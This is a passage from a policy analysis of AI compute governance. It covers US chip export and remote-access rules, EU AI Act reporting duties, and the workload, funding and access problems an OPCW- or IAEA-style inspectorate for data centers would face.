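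The withdrawal also created work, because the rule had rewritten some older license requirements and BIS did not immediately publish a replacement. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that compliance staff began to ask whether the older requirements were suspended too. Meanwhile, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere acquired advanced chips, sometimes on the assumption that they needed no license.

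On May 31, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that companies need a license to sell advanced chips to any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement is older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce the newer rule did not affect it. Companies that had assumed they didn't need a license could face penalties for past sales. BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, 18 months after deciding not to enforce it.

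### The rule of November 2026

The repeal was part of a new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. The government issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. BIS did not write the rule itself, and its announcement (BIS, 2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS reviews applications case by case. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need a license if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company's data center in Malaysia can therefore get chips with less delay than a Malaysian competitor's.

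The other main part covers customers who use chips without buying them. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a 2009 opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could rent them in another country. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

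The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

At 16 bits, an H100's TPP is about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, which is low by industry standards. On the Pareto curve used for the site counts, about 3,000 sites worldwide have at least that much capacity. Operators must add up the computing power they supply from linked data centers, so splitting a customer's work between two buildings doesn't avoid the rule.

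A data center that already serves such customers above the limit has until February 17, 2027 to get a license. One that starts doing so later needs a license at that point, even though its chips arrived legally. An operator therefore has to keep checking its customers, because a customer may expand or come under a Chinese parent company. Computing used only for recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) notes that the exemption also carries reporting requirements.

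A rough calculation suggests where most of the work will fall. It assumes that

- exporters file 1,000 more applications a year, as BIS expected for the three chip plants, and each takes officials 20 hours
- 200 exporters file monthly reports, and each report takes officials two hours
- a third of the 3,000 large sites are outside the United States, and each has 50 customers whose ownership takes two hours a year to check

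| Task | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Officials review license applications | 20,000 | 11 |
| Officials review monthly reports | 4,800 | 3 |
| Data centers check customers' ownership | 100,000 | 57 |

All these inputs are guesses, and the number of customers could easily be several times higher or lower. But customer checks would remain the largest item unless data centers had fewer than about 10 customers each. Official counts of license applications don't include these checks. Chip factories and packaging firms have to make similar checks on the companies that design the chips.

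The rules also create work for foreign governments. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that Singapore's ministries said they were talking to affected companies and US authorities. The United States has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which gives them a strong reason to build their own enforcement offices. It can also relax the rules for particular countries, as it did for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, according to BIS. Exporters have to update their procedures after each such change.

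### A US reporting rule that never took effect

Reporting on models and clusters involves far fewer companies. In September 2024, BIS proposed that American companies report every quarter if they planned a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations within six months. The rule would also have covered owners of clusters with fast internal networks and a speed above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s when counting 8-bit operations or 100,000 when counting 16-bit operations.

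A company above either threshold would have had to tell BIS about its plans, then answer questions about its security, the ownership of its model weights and the results of its safety tests. It would have had 30 days to answer. If its covered activities ended, it would have had to confirm this every quarter for almost two years.

BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 per quarterly report. At an assumed $150 an hour, the reporting would have cost the industry $750,000 a year.

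This estimate is more believable than half an hour per export license, since it allows time for engineers and lawyers to prepare answers. It leaves out the safety tests themselves, which companies would have had to report on but not carry out. The number of companies also looks about right two years later. In June 2026, ten companies owned the 25 known sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a few developers that rent their chips would also have had to report their training runs.

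The proposal lapsed for political reasons, and BIS never issued a final rule. The rule would have carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025.

### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties apply wherever the company is based.

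The European Commission's guidelines treat 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model capable of generating text or images is general-purpose. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s could reach that in about ten weeks. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Many small companies could therefore have at least some duties.

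The heavier duties begin at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model and protect it from theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Under the code of practice that most leading developers have signed, the deadline for a first incident report ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

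The Commission expected these duties to apply to five to 15 companies, about as many as under the American proposal. Twenty-six companies had signed the full code by the start of August 2025, including some that make only smaller models. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises all of them, had about 125 staff that year. That would be at least eight for every developer of the most advanced models, but many of the staff work on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the law.

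The number of models will probably strain the office before the number of companies does, because one developer can train several models above the threshold each year. If 15 companies each released four such models a year, the office would receive 60 sets of risk documents. At 300 hours per set, reviewing them would take 18,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten specialists. An office of 125 people could manage that if it could hire the specialists.

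### When one firm answers to several regulators

A developer that operates in several places must first work out which rules apply to it. The main rules and proposals measure different things.

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, heavier duties | Computation used for training | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| California's frontier AI law | Computation used for training, including later modifications | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
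| US proposal of 2024, clusters | Speed of the cluster | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second |
| US rule of November 2026 | Computing power supplied to certain foreign customers | 12 million TPP |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Size of the cluster | 16 H100-equivalents |

A company can't calculate one of these numbers from another. It needs training logs for the first two, hardware records for the third and fifth, and customers' ownership records for the fourth. Lawyers then have to decide, for example, whether two linked buildings count as one cluster under one rule and two under another.

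Deadlines differ as well. If an AI model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, its developer might have two days to report to the EU under the code of practice and 15 days to report to California. New York's law, which is due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The developer would have to send the first report before it knew much, then have the engineers who were still dealing with the incident write others in different formats.

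Two regulators can also control a single shipment. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for advanced American AI chips that leave or pass through the country, according to EconoTimes. A company moving such chips from Malaysia to Thailand may need permission from both the Malaysian and American governments, and either can delay the shipment. The overlap has some value because a smuggler has to deceive two governments instead of one.

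The cost of duplicate reporting is easy to estimate. If n firms each report to k regulators and a full report takes c hours a year, the total is

H = n × k × c.

Under mutual recognition, each regulator accepts a report prepared for another. If a firm files one full report and spends a further d hours on local requirements for each of the other regulators, the total is

H = n × (c + (k − 1) × d).

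For example, suppose that 15 firms report to 20 regulators, that a full report takes the 333 hours a year implied by the 2024 US estimate, and that local additions take a tenth of that. Separate reports would take 100,000 hours a year, or 57 full-time staff. Mutual recognition would reduce this to about 14,500 hours, or eight staff. Regulators would save time too. With quarterly reports, 20 separate regulators would carry out 1,200 full reviews a year, but only 60 if one regulator took the lead for each firm.

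The financial savings would hardly matter to the largest developers. At $150 an hour, 100,000 hours cost $15 million, which is about what Anthropic spends on computing in three or four hours. Smaller companies would benefit more, because they must learn the same rules with far fewer lawyers. Large developers would still benefit from faster decisions, because leaving chips idle costs them much more than the paperwork does.

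Some rules already let one filing or assessment replace several. For general-purpose models, the AI Office acts for all 27 EU members, so a developer doesn't have to file 27 separate reports. California's law lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting. Under the standing approval for chip plants in China, BIS assessed the buyer once instead of reviewing every shipment. BIS forecast that ending the approval for the three plants would add about 330 applications a year per plant.

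Mutual recognition works only if regulators define the important terms the same way and trust each other's checks. A shared form would help even without full trust, since a firm could collect the data once and each government could draw its own conclusions. Firms would want guarantees that their reports wouldn't reach competitors through a foreign ministry.

The United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's reviews. But if the 20 regulators in the example formed two groups, one around each country, and each group demanded its own full report, the total would be 19,000 hours a year, which is still 81% less than if all 20 acted separately.

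## What changes when inspection covers many firms and many states?

An inspectorate that covers thousands of private firms can visit only a small share of them each year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) covers about 5,000 industrial plants and inspects 200 a year, so the average plant is visited about once every 25 years. Each state that joins also needs laws, an office and entry arrangements for inspectors, even if it has nothing to inspect. Of the OPCW's 193 member states, 113 have no industrial plant subject to inspection.

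### How the OPCW covers private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is probably the closest precedent for inspecting commercial data centers, because most of the plants it covers belong to private companies. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) describes Schedule 1 as toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but companies don't make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals have significant uses that lead companies to make them in bulk. A fourth category covers other plants that produce organic chemicals and might be able to make materials for weapons.

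The table takes the number of plants at the end of 2024 from OPCW (2025) and the number of inspections in 2025 from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The average interval is the number of plants liable to inspection divided by the number of inspections in a year. The last column uses 2024 data.

| Category | Declared plants | Liable to inspection | Inspections in 2025 | Average interval | Inspector-days per inspection |
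|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 49 | 4.7 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 10 |
| Other plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 130 | 34 years | 8 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years | 11 |

The OPCW concentrates its inspections on the most dangerous chemicals. It visits a Schedule 1 plant about 15 times as often as a Schedule 3 plant, and each visit takes about twice as many inspector-days. Most plants are in the two categories it seldom visits.

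Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the number of inspectors at about 100. The inspectors worked 3,530 inspector-days in 2024, or about 35 each, and spent more than a third of that time on chemical weapons rather than industry. Visiting every plant once a year, with visits as long as they are now, would take about 45,000 inspector-days, about 20 times what industry inspections took in 2024.

Member states decide how many inspections to pay for. OPCW members approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would restore the number from before the COVID-19 pandemic (OPCW, 2025). India's delegation objected to the lower figure and argued that 241 would fit within a frozen budget (*Administrative and Financial Matters*). The OPCW's verification budget for 2026 is €33.2 million, or about €9,400 for each inspector-day worked in 2024, which is fairly close to the IAEA's €12,000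 per field day.

### Which plants get a visit?

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires companies to declare some plants that are not subject to inspection. According to India's National Authority for the convention, the inspection thresholds range from 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes a year for Schedule 2 chemicals and are 200 tonnes for the two larger categories. Half of the declared Schedule 2 plants fall below their inspection threshold.

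A compute regime could also set one threshold for declarations and a higher one for routine inspections. On the Pareto curve used for the site counts, about 2,500 sites would have to declare if the first threshold were 1,000 H100-equivalents. If routine inspections began at 10,000, inspectors would have about 380 sites to visit.

The OPCW uses a risk assessment to help choose which Schedule 2 plants to inspect, and chooses Schedule 3 and other plants at random. If it has already inspected a site under one category, that site should come up less often under the others. This matters because if selection were purely random, with every plant in the largest category having the same chance each year, more than a third would still have had no visit after 34 years.

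Inspectors also combine inspections into single trips. In 2024, 54 missions covered more than one inspection, 42 of them within a single country. If each of the 54 covered two inspections, the 200 inspections took 146 trips. An AI inspectorate could do the same where data centers are close together, as in parts of the United States, but a country with one covered site would still need its own trip unless a neighboring country also had a site.

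Inspectors mostly find incomplete paperwork. None of the 200 inspections in 2024 led the OPCW to record an "uncertainty" about a plant, and 11 raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 cases inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration, and three plants turned out not to be liable to inspection. A data center inspectorate should probably expect many wrong declarations in its first years, most of them from honest owners.

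### Protecting trade secrets

A chemical company may fear revealing a production method more than the inspection itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex requires the OPCW to request only the information it needs and to inspect in the least intrusive way that still works. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave.

The inspection reports are confidential too. At the end of a visit, the team leader and an official from the host country sign a preliminary report. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention says it receives the final report within 10 days for comment and treats these documents as highly protected. The OPCW's annual report gives totals by type of plant without naming companies, and it refers to one of the eight states that declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party", at that state's request.

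Chemical inspectors can often protect a company's secrets by checking only whether a listed chemical is present, rather than how the company makes its products. When they analyze a sample on site, they compare it with a database that held mass spectra (a kind of chemical fingerprint) for 4,711 known chemicals at the end of 2024. They took samples for analysis in only six of the 200 inspections that year.

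Checking a chip's serial number is a similarly narrow task, so the chemical rules could work well for an agency that only counts chips. They would protect AI developers much less if inspectors had to read code and training records, the secrets developers most want to keep.

### Could data centers have visits this rarely?

At the OPCW's overall rate, an agency with 10,000 covered sites would make about 390 inspections a year. If each inspection took 11 inspector-days and each inspector spent 35 days a year on inspections, the agency would need about 125 inspectors. If it followed the nuclear pattern, it would need about 2,100 inspectors for the same sites.

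The saving comes at the cost of a much lower chance of catching anyone. A cheater with a single site would have a 4% chance of a visit in any year. The chance is better against someone who spreads a training run over many sites. If k sites take part and each has a probability q of a visit, the probability that inspectors reach at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>.

With 20 sites, P is about 55% a year, although inspectors would still have to recognize what they saw. Random visits at this rate could discourage owners of small clusters from hiding or selling chips over several years. They would hardly ever interrupt a prohibited run, because MIRI estimates that 1,000 H100s can finish one in 12 days.

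### What if states inspect each other?

When only two states are involved, each can send its own inspectors to the other. With n states, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2,

which gives 1 pair for two states, 45 for ten and 1,225 for fifty. All 193 members of the chemical treaty would make 18,528 pairs. Each pair might need its own arrangements for access, visas and disputes.

The number of visits also grows if every state wants to inspect all the others' sites. Suppose 50 states have 20 covered sites each. Each site then receives 49 foreign teams instead of one, and its owner has to escort all of them. The world needs about 10,000 inspectors instead of 210.

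Few states would insist on inspecting every other state. Portugal has little reason to send a team to Indonesia if it trusts someone else's report. If the 50 states formed two groups, each with a joint team, there would be only one pair of inspecting parties. But small states would then depend on the leading power in their group to tell them what its inspectors had found. A common inspectorate avoids this dependence, provided its members trust it.

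Arms control treaties show the same pattern. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used an Uppsala University database of 33 treaties, which contains 99 compliance mechanisms, such as inspections, from 1959 to 2015. They distinguished inspectors that states send to each other from those of a new or existing international institution. Institutional inspectors appeared in 47.4% of multilateral cases and 4.9% of bilateral ones.

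These percentages are consistent with institutional inspectors in 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones. The difference is large, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the 99 mechanisms were independent. Treaties average three mechanisms each, and those in the same treaty are unlikely to be independent, so a few treaties with large inspectorates could account for much of the result. The data also cover only what negotiators chose, not whether it worked, and more than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors. The growth in the number of pairs is a better reason to expect that a regime with dozens of members would need a common inspectorate.

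For AI, the analysis proposes three layers: continuous monitoring, selective visits and automatic challenge inspections. The monitoring would use data on power grids, chip exports and cloud service use, and any data that operators volunteer. A sufficiently suspicious reading would trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

Making challenge inspections automatic would address states' reluctance to request them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it, but no state has ever asked for one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states tend not to use such powers against a violator with a powerful protector.

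However, an automatic trigger would depend heavily on good data, because even a small error rate could produce many false alarms. If these often sent inspectors into an uncooperative country at short notice, its government would have an excuse to leave the regime. The trigger would probably need several independent signs of a violation, and perhaps a quick human review.

A common inspectorate would still need tips from national intelligence about undeclared sites. In the Uppsala data, all 10 clauses that forbid interference with another state's satellites and other monitoring are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest including a similar clause in a multilateral AI treaty, which seems sensible given the need for tips.

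### What does each new state add?

Even a state with no covered site has to make several arrangements before inspectors can work there. The figures below cover the OPCW's 193 members. The figures for national laws are from the end of 2024, and the rest come from the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

- **An agreement.** The state has to join the treaty and may need a separate agreement on how inspections will work.
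- **National law.** By the end of 2024, 128 states had reported laws covering all the basic measures, 36 had reported partial laws, and 29 had not reported any.
- **A competent authority.** Someone has to collect declarations, answer questions and escort inspectors.
- **Visas.** Of the 193 states, 144 had issued or promised two-year visas, or required none. Another 29 issued visas for a year or less, and 20 had given no usable answer.
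- **Entry and communications.** There were 51 states that had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies.
- **Accepted inspectors.** The agency has to send each government a list of its inspectors, and the government can reject individuals.

These gaps remain 28 years after the Convention took effect. They are worst for short-notice inspections. MIRI's draft treaty would require access within 24 hours, which is unrealistic if an inspector first has to apply for a visa. A compute agency could require a state to arrange visas and points of entry before it becomes a full member, while it still has something to gain by cooperating.

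National law matters because an international agency usually can't compel a private company to do anything. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) enforces chemical weapons controls on companies. Its *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) describes legal duties on companies, universities and individuals to supply information and admit inspectors. The department deals with about 350 organizations a year and is the UK contact for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. According to DESNZ, the same office is responsible for the UK's overseas territories, so they don't each need an office of their own.

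A national authority therefore spares the international agency from dealing with thousands of firms, but the agency then depends on the authority to do its job well. In 2024, 102 states filed yearly declarations of past activities, and only 76 of them met the deadline. When the OPCW compared what exporting and importing states had declared for 2023, it found discrepancies in 567 (70%) of the 807 chemical transfers large enough to require a declaration.

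A chip registry should do better, since governments could compare serial numbers instead of tonnages. But the earlier staffing estimates are based on people reviewing no more than 5% of records, which may be too low for chips that cross borders.

The total staff needed by the agency and its members can be written as

W = aS + bn,

where S is the number of sites, a is the number of inspectors per site, n is the number of states and b is the number of officials each state needs whatever its size. On the nuclear pattern, a is about 0.21. If b is three, which is only a guess, then adding 80 states with one site each would require 17 more inspectors and 240 more officials. For countries with few chips, the regime could therefore save far more by simplifying the paperwork than by shortening visits.

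### Lighter rules for states with little nuclear material

The IAEA has had this problem for decades, because most countries have no nuclear power plants. In 1974 it introduced a standard small quantities protocol for states with little or no nuclear material. These states still sign a safeguards agreement, but the protocol suspends many of its duties.

The original small quantities protocol suspended too many safeguards for states with very little nuclear material. These states did not have to give the IAEA an initial report on all their nuclear material, and the agency could not use its right to carry out verification there. It therefore could not check whether a state had little enough material to qualify.

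The IAEA's Board of Governors recognized this as a weakness in 2005 and approved a revised version, which restores the initial report and the right to verify. Each state had to agree to the change, and by the end of 2024, 15 states still had the original version. The agency no longer draws conclusions about such states, so these 15 received none for 2024. This doesn't mean that the agency suspects them of anything.

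By mid-2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 had the old one, together just over half of the 191 states with safeguards agreements. States can outgrow the arrangement. According to the IAEA, Bolivia and Saudi Arabia gave up their protocols in 2024.

### Sharing the work within a region

Europe also reduces the work by using a regional inspectorate. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has had its own nuclear inspectors since soon after its founding treaty of 1957, and they now work for the European Commission. Nuclear operators in the EU report their material to the Commission, which checks the accounts and passes them to the IAEA. The IAEA therefore has one main counterpart for these accounts instead of 27.

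The IAEA has to reach its own conclusions, so it can't leave all the inspections to the European Commission. At first the two inspectorates duplicated some of each other's work. In 1992 they agreed to share equipment and laboratory analysis, and to send only one inspector when one could do the job. The agreement saves work because the IAEA can check the Commission's measurements without repeating every one.

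A shared inspectorate saves member states from each having to build their own. When the UK left Euratom, it had to expand its nuclear regulator, hire and train safeguards inspectors, and build a new accounting system for nuclear material that European inspectors had previously covered.

A regional body can also be much smaller. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint nuclear inspectorate in 1991. Its inspectors from each country check the other country's facilities, alongside the IAEA. Each country keeps some of the confidence that comes from inspecting its neighbor directly, while a permanent joint office handles the records.

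The EU is the obvious first candidate for a regional authority in a compute regime. Its AI Office already supervises developers of general-purpose models for all 27 members, although it has no inspectorate for data centers. If a regime of 50 states counted the EU's members as one party, it would have 24 parties and 276 pairs of parties instead of 1,225. Elsewhere, governments would first have to create a regional authority and give it powers over private companies, which could take longer than setting up national offices.

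### What would suit states with few AI chips?

A country with no covered site could come under a chip version of the small quantities protocol. At a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, perhaps 20 to 30 countries would host a covered site, so well over 100 could qualify. Each would file a short initial declaration of its chips and its largest cluster, then update it annually. The agency would keep its right to visit.

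The exemption should also have an expiry date. The IAEA needed each state's consent to replace the 1974 version, and some had not given it 20 years later. If a chip protocol lapsed every three years, the agency could improve the text without persuading governments to give up a permanent privilege.

Such exemptions are riskier for chips in one respect, because chips can be installed quickly. A country can't build a nuclear industry in a few months, but a company with $30 million could buy about 1,000 H100s and install them in an existing data center in that time. The protocol would therefore have to require notice before a large installation and impose full duties when the chips arrived. Sellers could also report their shipments, so the agency would not have to rely on a small country's own figures.

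With MIRI's threshold of 16, this approach would exempt far fewer states, because more than 100 countries probably have at least one covered cluster. Many of those clusters would be in universities or ordinary companies. If the regime aimed only to account for chips, OPCW-style random inspections would suit these sites better than frequent visits. A country with ten small sites, each with a 4% annual chance of a visit, would receive inspectors about once every two and a half years. MIRI's aim is stricter, so its regime would also need remote monitoring or consolidation into larger sites.

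A regional office makes the most sense for neighboring countries with a few covered sites each. They could share technical staff and a chip registry, while each government kept the legal power to admit inspectors. Countries with no covered sites would gain less, because the short declaration would already save them most of the work.

None of these lighter arrangements should exempt traders. Only 35 states have declared plants that handle Schedule 3 chemicals, but 124 took part in transfers of those chemicals in 2023. Similarly, a country with hardly any AI chips in use may have distributors that resell thousands of them, and the registry would need full records from those companies.

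## Where have inspection and control regimes stopped being workable?

Inspection regimes have mostly broken down because governments withheld money, refused access or rejected the rules. At large plutonium plants, inspection falls short because nobody can measure the material precisely enough. Workload was not the main cause of any of the large international failures. That is only partly reassuring, because an overloaded inspectorate usually visits fewer sites instead of collapsing, and no inspectorate has ever had to watch tens of thousands of sites continuously.

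### Was workload ever the main problem?

One way to test this is to ask whether twice as many inspectors would have prevented the failure.

| Case | What went wrong | Main cause | Would twice the staff have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA finances, 2026 | The agency expected to run out of cash in mid-August | Members paid late | No, the cash would have run out sooner |
| Iran since June 2025 | No inspections at the bombed nuclear sites | War, then refusal of access | No |
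| North Korea since 2009 | No inspections at all | The government expelled the inspectors | No |
| Large plutonium plants | Accounts can't rule out the loss of a bomb's worth | Measurement error | Slightly |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Governments never adopted it | The United States rejected its approach | No |

Chip smuggling comes closest to a failure from overload, since a US bureau with about a dozen officers abroad would probably catch more smugglers if it had more officers. Political objections ended the AI Diffusion Rule before anyone had to administer it, so it did not fail from overload. Some states receive no IAEA conclusion because of an outdated protocol, but that is a legal gap rather than overload.

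Overload is also easy to miss. On average, the OPCW visits each chemical plant open to inspection about once every 25 years, and this is not generally seen as a breakdown. A compute regime could likewise complete every planned inspection but visit sites too rarely to have much chance of catching a cheat.

### Money

The IAEA has money problems because its budget hardly grows and members pay late. The slow growth goes back to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the largest contributors to the United Nations system. In the 1980s the group began to insist on "zero real growth", which lets an agency's budget rise only with inflation. It later moved to "zero nominal growth", which doesn't allow even that increase. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, argues that these limits strained the IAEA's finances just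 as it gained members and took on harder work in Iraq and Iran.

If prices rise at a rate i, a frozen budget B is worth

B / (1 + i)<sup>t</sup>

after t years. At 3% inflation it loses about 14% of its value in five years. The IAEA can partly absorb that, because its number of sites is fairly stable. A compute inspectorate could not. If the number of covered sites doubled every year and the staff stayed the same, inspectors would have half as much time per site after one year and about 3% as much after five.

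Governments have filled some of the IAEA's gap with voluntary contributions, but these let donors choose which work to pay for.

Late payment can stop an agency even when its budget is large enough. In September 2023, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said he didn't know whether he could pay salaries in a month's time, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Two years later, he again described a "serious liquidity situation", according to the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). By May 2026, members still owed €124.2 million, equal to nearly a third of the dues for 2025, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026).

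In June 2026, Grossi told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and that without significant payments soon it would be unable to meet its legal obligations. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Together, the United States and China owe about 45% of the annual budget, and Pearls and Irritations reports that both increasingly pay late. If neither paid and everyone else paid in full, a year's dues would last until about July 20.

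None of these statements names an inspection that the agency cut. Despite the unpaid dues, it spent 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, slightly more than the year before. Its inspectors were still working at Iran's Bushehr power plant in mid-September 2026, a month after the date in Grossi's warning. The known savings are in staff benefits and delayed recruitment. So far the shortage seems to have harmed planning and staffing more than inspections, although delayed recruitment could leave the agency with fewer inspectors next year.

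*Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes reported limits on US funding for the IAEA and the OPCW, which could cause further trouble. The State Department considers that both agencies directly advance US security. The OPCW's members approved its reduced number of industry inspections for 2026 a year before these reports, so the funding limits don't explain that reduction.

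A compute regime would also depend on a few large payers, and the problem would be worse because the main contributors would also be the most inspected countries. The United States and China have received about 82% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022. Either could weaken the inspectors by paying late, and under the IAEA's rules a member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind.

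However, a compute regime would oversee a far richer industry. An inspectorate for 1,000 sites might cost €130 million a year, which could be covered by a levy of €10 on each of the roughly 13 million AI chips sold in 2026, a tiny fraction of their price. A handful of chip designers could collect the levy at the point of sale, and revenue would grow with the number of chips sold. Governments would still have to legislate the levy, and a reserve worth a year's spending would protect the agency if one of them later withheld the money.

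### Access

Before the June 2025 war, inspectors had more to do in Iran than in most countries. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, describes hundreds of inspections and more than 1,000 person-days of work a year. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. It told the IAEA about the newest, an enrichment plant at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began its attacks before they could.

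The table is based on two reports from the IAEA to its board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) and *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 13, 2025 | Israel attacks; the IAEA stops its checks and withdraws all inspectors by the end of the month |
| June 22, 2025 | The United States bombs three nuclear facilities |
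| July 2, 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the agency |
| End of August 2025 | Inspectors return to the undamaged Bushehr power plant |
| September 9, 2025 | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| November 20, 2025 | Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| Mid-February 2026 | Inspectors have now visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, but none of the bombed ones |
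| February 28, 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again; the IAEA stops all field verification |
| June 1–3, 2026 | Inspectors return to Bushehr, but nowhere else |

The most urgent question is the location of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had missed 17 months in a row. According to Rauf, the stock could fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a meter long. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

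In January 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no declared nuclear material had gone missing. In June, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States told the IAEA's board that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material it had been unable to verify, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

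Iran argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, and that attacks and threats make normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran is also concerned about secrecy, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program. The IAEA replies that the agreement remains in force and that Iran can't make cooperation depend on the threats ending. It has offered to discuss special procedures for the damaged sites.

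Inspectors at the bombed sites would face unexploded weapons, toxic uranium compounds and tonnes of rubble, and Iran has reason to fear another attack. But Iran let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged facilities between the two rounds of strikes, so danger alone doesn't explain why it gave them no information about the damaged ones. The agency had the staff and says it could resume work at short notice.

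In June, a US-Iranian memorandum called for an end to military operations, according to UN Geneva's *Iran*, and Euronews' *IAEA chief* (2026) quoted Grossi a few days later as saying inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen". They hadn't happened by late November. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack.

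A host government could shut inspectors out of data centers just as easily. The register of covered sites would also serve as a list of targets. MIRI favors large sites partly because other states could disable them more easily in a crisis. A government that expected an attack would have a strong reason to leave its most valuable cluster off the register.

A gap in inspections would have different consequences for chips than for uranium, though. Running chips need power and cooling, which satellites can often detect at large sites, while a uranium cylinder can sit unnoticed in a tunnel for years. When inspectors returned, they could check the chips against their old list of serial numbers, but they might never learn what the chips had computed. In 17 months, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete more than 4,000 training runs of the size that MIRI would prohibit.

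Missing chips also lose importance faster than missing uranium. A million H100-equivalents make up about 2.5% of the world's computing capacity today. If capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year, the same chips would make up about 0.14% after three years. This helps only if the regime is meant to control the most powerful models rather than a fixed capability.

### Precision

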